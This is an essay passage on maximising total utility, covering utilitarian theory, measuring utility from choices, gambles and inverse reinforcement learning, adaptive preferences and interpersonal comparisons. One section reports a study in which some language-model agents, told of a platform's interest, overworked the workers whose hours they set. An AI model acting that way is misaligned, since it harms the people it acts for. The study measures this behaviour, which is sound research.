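# Maximising total utility: measurement, hidden welfare and lasting inequality

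## What maximising total utility means

Utilitarianism is the moral view that the best thing to do is whatever produces the most well-being in total, counting everyone's well-being equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick set out its classic versions in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Economists later used total well-being as one way to score policies, and engineers sometimes make it the objective of a machine that serves several people at once.

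The criterion itself fits on one line. Suppose a choice affects n people. Write $u_i(x)$ for the utility of person i under option x, meaning a number for how good x is for that person. Then choose the x that makes

$$W(x) = u_1(x) + u_2(x) + \dots + u_n(x)$$

as large as possible. Take an imaginary village of three people, Ana, Ben and Cal, who can leave things as they are, build a road that runs past Cal's window, or pay for a clinic that only Ana needs.

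| Option | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay as they are | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Road | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Clinic | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The clinic has the highest total, 20, although it leaves Ben and Cal worse off. The road has the lowest total of the three, although it would beat staying put in a vote, two to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes the usual slogan, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", as misleading because a large loss to a few people can outweigh small gains to many.

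The same three people exist whichever option they choose. Because n is fixed, the option that maximises total utility also maximises the average, W(x)/n. The two goals can differ only when the options would bring different numbers of people into existence, a problem that has its own literature and is outside the scope here.

### The parts of the criterion

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, divide utilitarianism into three claims: we should judge actions by their consequences, judge consequences by welfare alone, and combine people's welfare by adding it up. Chappell and colleagues, in *Types of utilitarianism*, list equal weight for everyone as a separate claim. The plain sum already gives everyone equal weight, because no $u_i$ has a multiplier.

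If acts are judged only by their consequences, the kind of act and what happened beforehand have no independent weight. A promise matters only through the effects of keeping or breaking it. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart, who defends utilitarianism, imagines an opponent who agrees that action A would have better total consequences than B but still thinks A unjust, because the agent promised to do B. People can therefore agree about every outcome and still disagree about what to do. Because nobody knows outcomes for certain in advance, utilitarians often use expected totals, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In an example from Chappell and colleagues, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives gives an expected 100 lives saved, more than the 75 expected from a 50% chance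 of saving 150.

*Welfarism*, the claim that only welfare counts, excludes any value that isn't good or bad for somebody. A welfarist can object to inequality because it makes people miserable, but not because inequality is bad in itself. She also can't hold that a wicked man's suffering is good precisely because it is bad for him. Sen and Williams describe this step as reducing everything there is to know about n people to n numbers.

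Adding then reduces the n numbers to one. The clinic's 12, 4, 4 has the same total as 4, 4, 12, or as 20 divided evenly. Sen and Williams compare the people in this calculation to petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption, where it makes no difference which tank the fuel is in. Adding also means that enough small benefits can outweigh one huge one, so preventing enough mild headaches is worth more than saving a life. Some people find that hard to accept. Chappell and colleagues reply that most of us tolerate some deaths from high speed limits for the convenience of many drivers. This reply is only partly convincing, because a driver on a fast road is largely trading a small risk to herself for her own convenience. Someone could accept that trade and still deny that preventing many strangers' headaches can outweigh saving another stranger's life.

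The agent's own well-being counts the same as anyone else's. Smart calls the attitude behind utilitarianism benevolence and contrasts it with pure altruism, which can't serve as a general rule because when two men each try to let the other through a door first, neither gets through. Giving each unit of well-being equal weight doesn't require giving people equal shares of it, so the clinic's split of 12, 4 and 4 is consistent with equal weight.

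A theorist can drop one of these claims and keep the rest. The maximin rule, which ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person, still judges options by their consequences for welfare but doesn't add utilities across people. A parent who counts her own child's utility three times still adds, but no longer gives everyone equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides the classic theory more finely, into eleven claims. Most pairs of them are logically independent, so an argument for one is rarely an argument for all of them.

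### Three meanings of "utility"

So far $u_i$ has stood for how good something is for a person, whatever that goodness consists in. Writers have used the word "utility" for three different things.

For the classic utilitarians, felt pleasure minus pain is what ultimately counts. Bentham held that push-pin, a trivial game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Mill ranked some pleasures above others in quality, based on the preferences of people who had experienced both. Smart tests the pleasure view by imagining a worker who does a full day at the office or factory and spends his evenings at a switch that stimulates the pleasure regions of his brain. The idea comes from experiments on rats in the 1950s. If the pleasure is great enough and has no bad after-effects, a pure hedonist has to call a society of such people a success. Smart admits that he is strongly inclined to disagree.

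On the second meaning, utility is the degree to which a person gets what she prefers. Someone who would rather write a book than sit at the switch is then better off writing the book, even if it is less pleasant. But people can prefer things that are bad for them. A man may prefer to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is beer, when it is acid. Sen and Williams raise the harder case of people under a severely oppressive regime who lack the courage to desire freedom. Because they don't desire it, a total of satisfied preferences would give no weight to their lack of freedom.

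The third meaning is the one economists use. A utility function is any assignment of numbers to options that gives x a higher number than y exactly when the person prefers x to y. The numbers record only how she ranks the options, not how she feels or what is good for her. In this sense, the option she most prefers has the highest utility by definition.

In *Lessons from economics*, Broome thinks the shared word "utility" has caused mistakes, and would like people to stop using it for a person's good altogether. First, economists tend to assume that one thing is better for a person than another whenever she prefers it, but the example of the acid drinker shows that this can be false. The second mistake, which is worse, concerns the theory of choice under risk. There, utilities must do more than rank options, because the utility of a gamble must equal the probability-weighted average of the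 utilities of its possible results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms. Many economists then treat those numbers as a measure of how good each result is for the person, which the proof does not support.

A small case, adapted from one of Broome's, makes the gap visible. Suppose that a day is good for a woman in proportion to the hours she spends on philosophy, so that the second hour is exactly as good for her as the first. Suppose also that she prefers one hour for certain to a coin toss between two hours and none, which seems sensible enough. Her risk-based utilities must then satisfy

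$$u(1) > \tfrac{1}{2}u(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(2)$$

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(2) must be below 2, for example 1.4. Her second hour then adds only 0.4, though by assumption it does her as much good as the first. An official who added such numbers across people would count her second hour for less than her first only because she is cautious about gambles. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951, in a passage Broome quotes, that the distribution of income would depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling".

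The economist John Harsanyi disagreed with Arrow. He held that these numbers express how much importance people attach to their various needs and interests, and so belong in ethics. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi here, but that Harsanyi's own theorems supply a much better argument for the same conclusion. That argument is part of the case for adding utilities.

The word "utility" is hard to avoid because the literature on adding utilities uses it everywhere. Here it means, as in the formula, a number for how good an outcome is for one person. A note marks each place where it matters whether that number stands for felt happiness, satisfied preference or well-being. "Welfare" means how well someone's life is actually going, whether or not her choices or answers show it.

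### Ordinal and cardinal scales

What utility numbers represent is a separate question from how much information they contain. Here are one person's utilities for three flats, followed by two ways of rewriting them.

| Flat | u | u² | 32 + 1.8u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a garden | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| In the centre | 6 | 36 | 42.8 |
| In the suburbs | 4 | 16 | 39.2 |

If utility is *ordinal*, only the order of the numbers matters. Any increasing transformation, one that always gives the larger of two numbers the larger result, preserves that order, so all three columns describe this person equally well.

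If utility is *cardinal*, the relative sizes of differences are also meaningful. In the first column, the step from the centre to the garden (4) is twice the step from the suburbs to the centre (2). Squaring changes the steps to 64 and 20, a ratio of 3.2. The last column keeps the ratio at 2, with steps of 7.2 and 3.6. Only transformations of the form a + bu, with b above 0, preserve cardinal information, since they just move the zero and change the size of the unit. (The last column uses 32 and 1.8, the constants that convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, which are also cardinal scales.) Even a cardinal scale doesn't support the statement that the garden flat is two and a half times as good as the suburban one, because that ratio is 2.5 in the first column and about 1.3 in the last.

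Adding utilities requires more than ordinal information. If we relabel Ana's 12 for the clinic as 6.5 in the village example, her ranking of the three options stays the same, but the clinic's total falls to 14.5 and staying put now has the highest total.

### From one person to several

The Pareto criterion judges options for a group using only each person's ranking of them. On the weak version, x is better than y if everyone is better off under x. The strong version requires only that at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Suppose the village could put a bench outside Cal's house, giving 5, 5, 6. The bench is then better than the status quo on the strong version, and this conclusion doesn't require comparing Cal with Ana. However, the criterion ranks few pairs of options. It doesn't rank any two of the original three, since each change makes somebody worse off.

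Even this modest rule depends on how utility is defined. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, two men both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. It would be odd to conclude from their unanimous preference that the duel is good for both of them.

Ranking the remaining cases requires a *social welfare function*, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into a single ranking or score. Examples include the sum, maximin and Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's utilities. A change that passes the strong Pareto test always raises the sum, because no term falls and at least one rises. But a change can raise the sum without passing the test, as in the clinic example.

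Different rules call for different comparisons between people. A comparison of *levels* is a judgment that Ana is better off than Ben. A comparison of *differences* is a judgment that Ana would gain more from the clinic than Ben would lose. The sum requires only the second kind, because the gap between two totals is made up entirely of individual gains and losses:

$$W(x) - W(y) = [u_1(x) - u_1(y)] + \dots + [u_n(x) - u_n(y)]$$

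Adding 100 to all of Ben's numbers raises every total in the village by 100, so their order doesn't change. But dividing all of Ana's numbers by 10 changes the totals to 10.5 for staying put, 7.6 for the road and 9.2 for the clinic, so staying put replaces the clinic as the option with the highest total. Both versions of Ana's scale represent Ana equally well, so cardinal information about her alone can't show which version to add to Ben's.

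### A criterion, or a way of deciding?

An old objection to utilitarianism is that nobody could calculate all the effects of every act on every person for all time. The standard answer distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an option right, from a decision procedure, which is how someone chooses. Bentham didn't expect people to go through his calculation before "every moral judgment". Similarly, a golfer doesn't work through the physics before each shot, even though the ball obeys physical laws.

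Smart argues that utilitarians should often follow habits and rules instead of calculating. A man who sees someone drowning has no time to ask whether the victim is a dangerous criminal, but he knows that rescue is almost always right, so he jumps in. Habits and rules also guard against bias. Someone who has informally promised to take the worse-paid of two jobs may well talk himself into thinking that the better-paid one would do more good, and he is more likely to choose well if he keeps his word. G. E. Moore argued, on utilitarian grounds, that people should never reason as utilitarians in particular cases, but Smart thinks this exaggerates both the usefulness of rules and the strength of unconscious bias. People can still consult the utilitarian criterion when they choose which rules and habits to adopt, which answers critics who say that a criterion nobody consults has no force. Similarly,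 an investor who cares only about total return may decide to buy an index fund and stop picking stocks.

The distinction is harder to rely on in public policy. Sen and Williams observe that a complex, open society plausibly needs general rules that officials can explain, in a way that a private person does not. They also point out that a utilitarian criterion of public action assumes a public agent, a supreme body that chooses states of affairs for everyone, which a society may not have or want.

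A learning machine is clearly a chooser, and its designers have to write down its objective. An *agent* is a program that chooses actions in response to what it observes, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them. At each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, often with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 give a return of 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. W is a sum across people rather than over time, so a designer who wants the agent to maximise W has to build the reward from several people's utilities.

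This assumes that we know the $u_i$, but nobody can observe utility directly. We would have to infer it from people's choices or answers, which may not be possible. Even if it is, we would need a way to put Ana's numbers and Ben's on a common scale. And if we solved both problems, we would still need a reason to add the numbers rather than combine them in a way that takes account of who has what.

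## Inferring a person's utility from choices

Economists usually infer utility from choices. If a woman takes one thing when she could have had another, she presumably prefers it, and enough of these choices should show what her preferences are. The resulting numbers measure how well her preferences are satisfied, not her well-being, and even her preferences are hard to identify.

### From purchases to a ranking

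In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases alone. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another *reveals* a preference for the one she bought. Suppose that bread costs £1 and fish £2, and she spends £10 on basket A, which holds 2 loaves and 4 fish. Basket B, with 4 loaves and 2 fish, would have cost only £8, so she reveals a preference for A over B. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £10 on B although A would now have cost £8. No utility function that rises with the amounts of bread and fish can fit both weeks, because it would have to rank A above B and B above A.

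Contradictions can also run through longer chains, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that such cycles are the only thing that can go wrong. Take any chain of purchases in which the shopper could each time have afforded the next basket in the chain. Afriat's condition is that, when she bought the last basket, the first one did not cost less than she spent. If a finite set of purchases meets the condition, some increasing utility function makes every purchase the best she could afford. If it fails the condition, no such function exists. To build the function, one looks for a utility number $U_t$ and a positive weight $\lambda_t$ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

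$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the basket she bought on occasion t and $p_t$ lists the prices, so the last term is how much more basket s costs than basket t at those prices.

The shopper can pass this test without revealing whether she prefers A or B. If she buys B when bread is cheap and A when fish is cheap, her purchases are consistent, but the other basket always cost more than she spent. In Afriat's function, each extra loaf also adds no more utility than the one before. This is not evidence about the shopper because, as *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes, Afriat's result means that one can always assume convex preferences (roughly, a liking for mixed baskets over extreme ones) when the data are purchases. Purchases therefore yield only ordinal utility, which is not enough for adding.

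### From gambles to a scale

Choices between gambles supply the relative sizes of differences. Take the person with the three flats, and suppose we know only that she ranks the garden flat first, the central one second and the suburban one last. Give the best flat a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Both numbers are arbitrary. Now offer her either the central flat for certain or a lottery that gives her the garden flat with probability p and the suburban flat otherwise. At p = 0.8 she takes the lottery, at p = 0.1 she takes the central flat, and further questions narrow the gap until we find that she is indifferent at p = 1/3. At that point the central flat has the same utility as the lottery, so

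$$u(\text{centre}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If we had put the worst flat at 4 and the best at 10, the central flat would have come out at 4 + 6/3 = 6, the figure in the first column of the earlier table. Endpoints of 39.2 and 50 give 42.8, as in the last column. Endpoints of 16 and 100, as in the squared column, would put the central flat at 44, but the figure there is 36. The squared column therefore matches her ranking of the flats but not her choices under risk.

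The method works if a person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. She must be able to rank every pair of lotteries, without cycles. *Continuity* ensures that an indifference probability exists. *Independence* means that if we mix each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, her preference between the two doesn't change. The method relies most on independence, because it lets us predict her choices among complicated lotteries from her choices among a few simple ones.

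Many people violate it. In a case that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, adapted here to pounds, people first choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of £5 million. With u(0) = 0, the first choice requires 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) and the second requires the opposite. We can't tell from these choices whether people are making a mistake or care about something that the list of prizes leaves out, such as how it would feel to turn down a certain fortune and end up with nothing.

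### From behaviour over time to a reward

Few people would answer lottery questions about everything that matters to them, but they leave long records of what they did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from such records, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a high return. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms for the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

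An analyst first describes the person's situation as a set of states, the actions open to her in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. He then guesses a reward for every action in every state, works out how someone with that reward would behave, compares the result with the record, and revises the guess until the two match. Because people don't always do the same thing in the same situation, most methods allow for noise. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. A common assumption is that the person takes action a with probability

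$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

When σ is close to zero she almost always takes the best action, and when it is large she chooses almost at random.

Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had arrived at the same formula in the 1980s. Economists interpret it differently. If a commuter takes the slow road, they assume she had a reason that they couldn't observe. One early version of the method in machine learning treats the same choice as an error. The two interpretations can give the same prediction but different conclusions about whether the slow road was good for her.

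The approach works well for prediction. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, improving a measure of route quality by 16–24%. They also describe a study of Danish drivers, in which economists estimated preferences under Denmark's very high tax on new cars and then simulated other taxes. A lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would raise more revenue, cut emissions, and leave most citizens better off by the drivers' estimated preferences.

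### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect record of behaviour doesn't determine the reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which always fits because it makes every way of behaving optimal. Rawat and Rust give a less obvious example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This fits her behaviour perfectly and amounts to claiming that she likes doing whatever she does.

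A more troublesome family comes from *shaping*. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. They also proved that, apart from positive linear rescaling, no other change is sure to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

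A woman walks to work through a café every morning, though she could go straight there. The two rewards below differ by a shaping term with h = 4 at the café and h = 0 elsewhere. Future rewards are not discounted.

| Step | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home to café | −1 | 3 |
| Café to office | 3 | −1 |
| Home straight to office | 1 | 1 |

Under both rewards the café route earns 2 and the direct route 1, so both predict what she does. On Reward 1 she puts up with the café to get a pleasant walk afterwards, while on Reward 2 she loves the café and dislikes the walk. A city official who wanted to improve her morning would need to know which reward is hers, but he could not find out by watching which route she takes, however many mornings he watched. The ambiguity matters even more if he is choosing where she should start. Shaping changes the value of starting in a state s by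 exactly −h(s), because the other terms cancel along the way. Starting at the café is therefore worth 3 on Reward 1 and −1 on Reward 2.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that the problem remains even when we know the optimal behaviour perfectly. Work from 2025 and 2026 describes more exactly what remains unknown. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states as a theorem that, under the noisy-choice model, behaviour in one environment fixes rewards for state–action pairs only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that behaviour also leaves open the rewards for things the person never does.

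One of the two main ways to address this problem is to assume part of the answer. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choice probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions, so an analyst has to add a constraint that picks one reward from the set that fits the choices, for instance by treating the reward for one action in each state as known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction in which the researchers set the reward for giving up on the story to zero. This is reasonable for giving up on a story but much less so for leaving a job or a marriage. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits past behaviour perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions for new circumstances may be too.

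The other way to narrow down the reward is to observe the same person in a different environment. On her day off, the woman's trip would end at the café. She would then stay home under Reward 1 and go out under Reward 2, so observing her on one free Friday could show which reward fits. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant, if the person behaves as the model assumes. Researchers can't often change people's circumstances to create a second environment, but they can still make some predictions without one. Rawat and Rust report work from 2021 and 2026 showing that certain predictions are the same for every reward in the set.

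The set of rewards that fit a person's choices also depends on how rational we assume the person is. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines a separate "feasible set" of rewards for each of three models of behaviour, one with perfect optimisation and two with different kinds of noise. The worst problem is that all three assume people get what they want more often than not.

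### Wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and bad habits. We see only the behaviour, π = p(R), and want to recover R.

Without assumptions about the planner p, a person's reward can't be inferred from her behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. The woman who goes to the café every morning might want to do exactly what she does and be good at getting what she wants. She might also want nothing and act from habit, or hate the café and always pick the worst option available. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer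 knows exactly what she does in every state. If a machine picked one of the compatible rewards and maximised it, the loss could be at least half as large as the worst one possible.

One might reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. This is what scientists do when many theories fit the data, and it usually works. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Any such pair is enough to generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three café explanations, so all three are close to the minimum. Simplicity can't even tell a reward from its opposite. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then

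$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and the two explanations differ in length by little more than a couple of minus signs.

They also argue that the explanation we would regard as true is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for instance, how far irrelevant numbers sway people's bids. In one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about Allais's gambles, participants differed over which answer was rational, and some switched after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their case is a conjecture, and all their results on simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language. The result about opposites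 seems to me the most damaging logically, because it requires only that the language can express a minus sign briefly.

People nevertheless routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which we didn't learn from behaviour alone. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players based on the assumption that a server wants only to win the game. Given this assumption, departures from the best serving strategy are evidence about the players' mistaken beliefs. Outside sport, we rarely know the goal so well. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, if someone takes a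 long route because she wrongly thinks the short one is dangerous, the learned reward can make it look as if she enjoys long walks.

Recent work makes progress by assuming a particular theory of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour through imperfect memory, but acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for realistically sophisticated agents. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models that play repeated games. It estimates their preferences together with a tendency to repeat moves, a tendency to plan only one step ahead, and occasional lapses. If a model keeps making the same move, the method can assign some probability to a preference for the result and some to a tendency to repeat moves, where a simpler method would have to pick one. This is an improvement, but the uncertainty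 it reports covers only these three kinds of error. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

### Choices that miss welfare

Even if we knew exactly what a person wants and what mistakes she makes when choosing, her preferences could still be a poor guide to her welfare.

Ignorance is the easiest case, as with the man who mistakes acid for beer. Addiction is harder, because the addict may know all the facts. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, uses a model in which people act on a mixture of long-run utility $u^L$ and short-run utility $u^S$:

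$$U = \lambda u^L + (1-\lambda)u^S$$

Suppose a cigarette is worth −3 in the long run and 5 in the short run, and refusing it is worth 0. At home, with λ = 0.8, smoking scores −1.4 and the smoker refuses. In a pub full of smokers, λ falls to 0.4, smoking scores 1.8, and he smokes. If only $u^L$ counts as his welfare, smoking in the pub is a mistake. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a rival theory, in which an addict makes no mistake because he follows a consistent plan that takes future harm into account.

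Concern for others causes a different problem. In the village, the clinic lowers Ben's own well-being from 5 to 4. Suppose he supports it anyway, for Ana's sake. If we infer his utility from that choice, we must put it above 5 with the clinic, say at 7, and the total rises from 20 to 23 although nobody's life has improved. We have counted Ana's gain twice, once in her 12 and again in Ben's 7. Amartya Sen's essay *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two motives. With *sympathy*, Ben feels better because Ana does, so part of the extra utility is real. With *commitment*, he does what he thinks is right even at a cost to himself, so his choice is no evidence that he is better off.

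People can also come to want only what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, Jon Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. Sen has argued that people in lasting poverty, like those under an oppressive regime, often limit their desires to what seems possible. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water and did not see their situation as wrong until a government programme encouraged them to. Their discontent then rose. On a simple count of satisfied preferences, the programme did harm because it gave the women wants they couldn't yet satisfy, and this is a strong reason to doubt such a count.

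This doesn't mean we should ignore every preference that has adapted to circumstances. A pianist who injures her hand and grows to love teaching has adapted, and most people would say she has done well. Elster distinguishes this kind of deliberate change from the fox's unconscious one. Many disabled people also report good lives, and outsiders have been too quick to dismiss this as resignation.

### Correcting the preferences

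Defenders of the preference view reply that they never meant to count every preference. Harsanyi counted those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully and calmly, and he excluded hostile preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy. Under these conditions, the man with the glass of acid would know what it was and not want to drink it, and the smoker might not want the cigarette outside the pub.

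This handles ignorance well. We can tell the man what is in the glass and watch him put it down, without any theory of what makes his life go well. The other cases don't allow such a clean test. Zhu describes a standard in behavioural economics based on the preferences people would endorse under better conditions, free of error and failures of self-control. To apply it to the smoker, we have to decide that home offers better conditions for choosing than the pub. The women in Andhra Pradesh wanted different things before and after the programme, which gave them more than information. If we count only their later preferences, it is partly because we already think clean water and enough food are good for people.

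The women might later endorse the change, as a defender of the corrected-preference view can argue, but people also come to approve of changes that harmed them, including some that others forced on them. Defenders must therefore either accept whatever the changed person endorses or use some prior idea of welfare to judge which changes are improvements. The second option seems more plausible, and it means that choices are evidence about welfare rather than the definition of it.

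### What brain measurements can add

Measurements of the brain might seem to offer a way round the argument about which choices are mistakes. The best-known signal comes from neurons that release dopamine. They fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once it has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the burst comes at the cue, and firing dips if the reward then fails to arrive. This closely matches the *prediction error* in reinforcement learning,

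$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

the gap between how things turned out and how valuable the animal's situation had seemed, with V standing for its estimate of future reward.

Zhu argues that brain data can distinguish between two theories of decision that fit the same choices, provided they imply different brain signals for those choices. For example, Becker and Murphy's theory of a consistent planner and the cue-based account of the smoker in the pub can predict the same uptake of smoking, the same response to expected price rises and the same stated wish to quit, but they predict different patterns of prediction error. Brain data may also show when a cue starts to affect someone, which people recall poorly afterwards.

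We can't determine from the data which standard of welfare to use. Zhu argues that the standard plays no part in producing either the choices or the signals, so the probability of the data is the same whichever standard we adopt. If one standard counts long-run utility and another counts short-run utility, a policy that suppresses smoking cues can be good by one and bad by the other, and no scan can show which standard is right.

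Even the first use still lies mostly in the future. Zhu gives the example of Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which uses date of birth to determine who may buy tobacco. The government's assessment valued a year of healthy life at £70,000 and used no brain measurements. Most existing evidence on smokers comes from tasks in which they look at smoking cues in a scanner, and it doesn't reveal the prediction errors in actual purchases. Zhu makes the same point about AI systems trained on pooled human judgments. Their internal reward signal is a quantity in a computation, and someone still has to argue that it represents what is good for the user.

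### When an AI agent makes the choice

If a software agent picks a person's shifts or sets her hours, her behaviour may reflect the agent's objective as much as her own. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses how this affects income tax.

In the standard theory, a worker with productivity θ who works ℓ hours earns y = θℓ, and the government sees only y. It can still infer something about her welfare because she chooses her own hours, working until the after-tax pay for another hour is just worth the effort. If a small tax rise leads her to work slightly less, the pay she loses and the effort she saves roughly cancel, so the change in hours has no first-order effect on her welfare. The government needs to count only the tax she pays and the revenue it gains or loses.

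This inference fails when an agent sets the worker's hours. Suppose the last hour pays a worker $15 after tax, but she would need $18 to make the effort worthwhile. Her agent has overworked her, so a tax rise that leads it to cut that hour gives her a direct gain of $3. Another worker with the same pay and hours, who would need only $12, loses $3 from the same cut. Zhang and colleagues construct pairs of economies in which incomes and responses to tax are identical but the tax affects welfare differently. In one pair, the economies differ only in the rules the agents follow, and in another, only in the workers' preferences. The first pair shows the new problem, which is that the government now has to know about the agent as well as the worker.

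Zhang and colleagues also tested how language models behave in such a role, with 4,500 runs across five models. Each model chose weekly hours from 27 options, each shown with a score that combined income, fatigue and unmet need. When told to act as a faithful assistant, the models chose the highest-scoring hours in all 450 runs. When other instructions added a platform's interest in getting more work done, the models diverged.

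| Model | Above best hours | Below best hours | At best hours | Average difference (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 9 | 0 | 711 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | 684 | −0.07 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | 635 | −0.70 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | 513 | +1.54 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | 496 | +0.15 |

Qwen's average is close to zero only because its many increases and decreases nearly cancel. GPT-mini's and Qwen's increases mainly affected the lowest-paid workers in the experiment. No real worker gained or lost anything, and the researchers wrote the score themselves, so the experiment shows that agents' rules differ but doesn't measure how much harm they do. A follow-up test suggests that the models relied heavily on the score. They picked the best option in all 89 valid responses when shown scores, but in only 3 of 89 when shown just the underlying facts about income, need and fatigue.

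A government that can't see an agent's rule may still narrow down its effects. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the agent's logs, the occasions when workers overrode it, and surveys of the hours people want. The surveys help only if people answer honestly. Each source rules out some combinations of preferences and rules. If the worker does more hours than she would choose under every remaining combination, a small cut in her hours makes her better off, even though nobody knows her utility function.

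## Comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose a town has to choose between two policies. Policy X gives Ann a utility of 6 and Ben a utility of 2, while policy Y gives Ann 3 and Ben 4. X has the larger sum, 8 against 7. If we double Ben's numbers, he still prefers Y and would accept and refuse exactly the same gambles, but his utilities become 4 and 8, and Y now has the larger sum, 11 against 10.

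As with Ana's numbers in the village, no choice of Ben's can show which version to use, so we need an exchange rate. If one of Ben's units is worth k of Ann's, then

$$W(X)-W(Y)=(6+2k)-(3+4k)=3-2k$$

so X is better when k is below 1.5, and Y is better when k is above it. To add up utilities across a whole population, we need such a rate for everyone in it.

### What Robbins denied

In 1871, the economist William Stanley Jevons allowed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but wrote that we could never discover the difference if it were the same "in all directions". *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes the passage at length.

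Many economists still compared one person's utility with another's. Alfred Marshall wrote that a pound gives an ordinary poor man much more satisfaction than it gives an ordinary rich man. This idea became the theoretical basis for progressive taxation, according to *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989).

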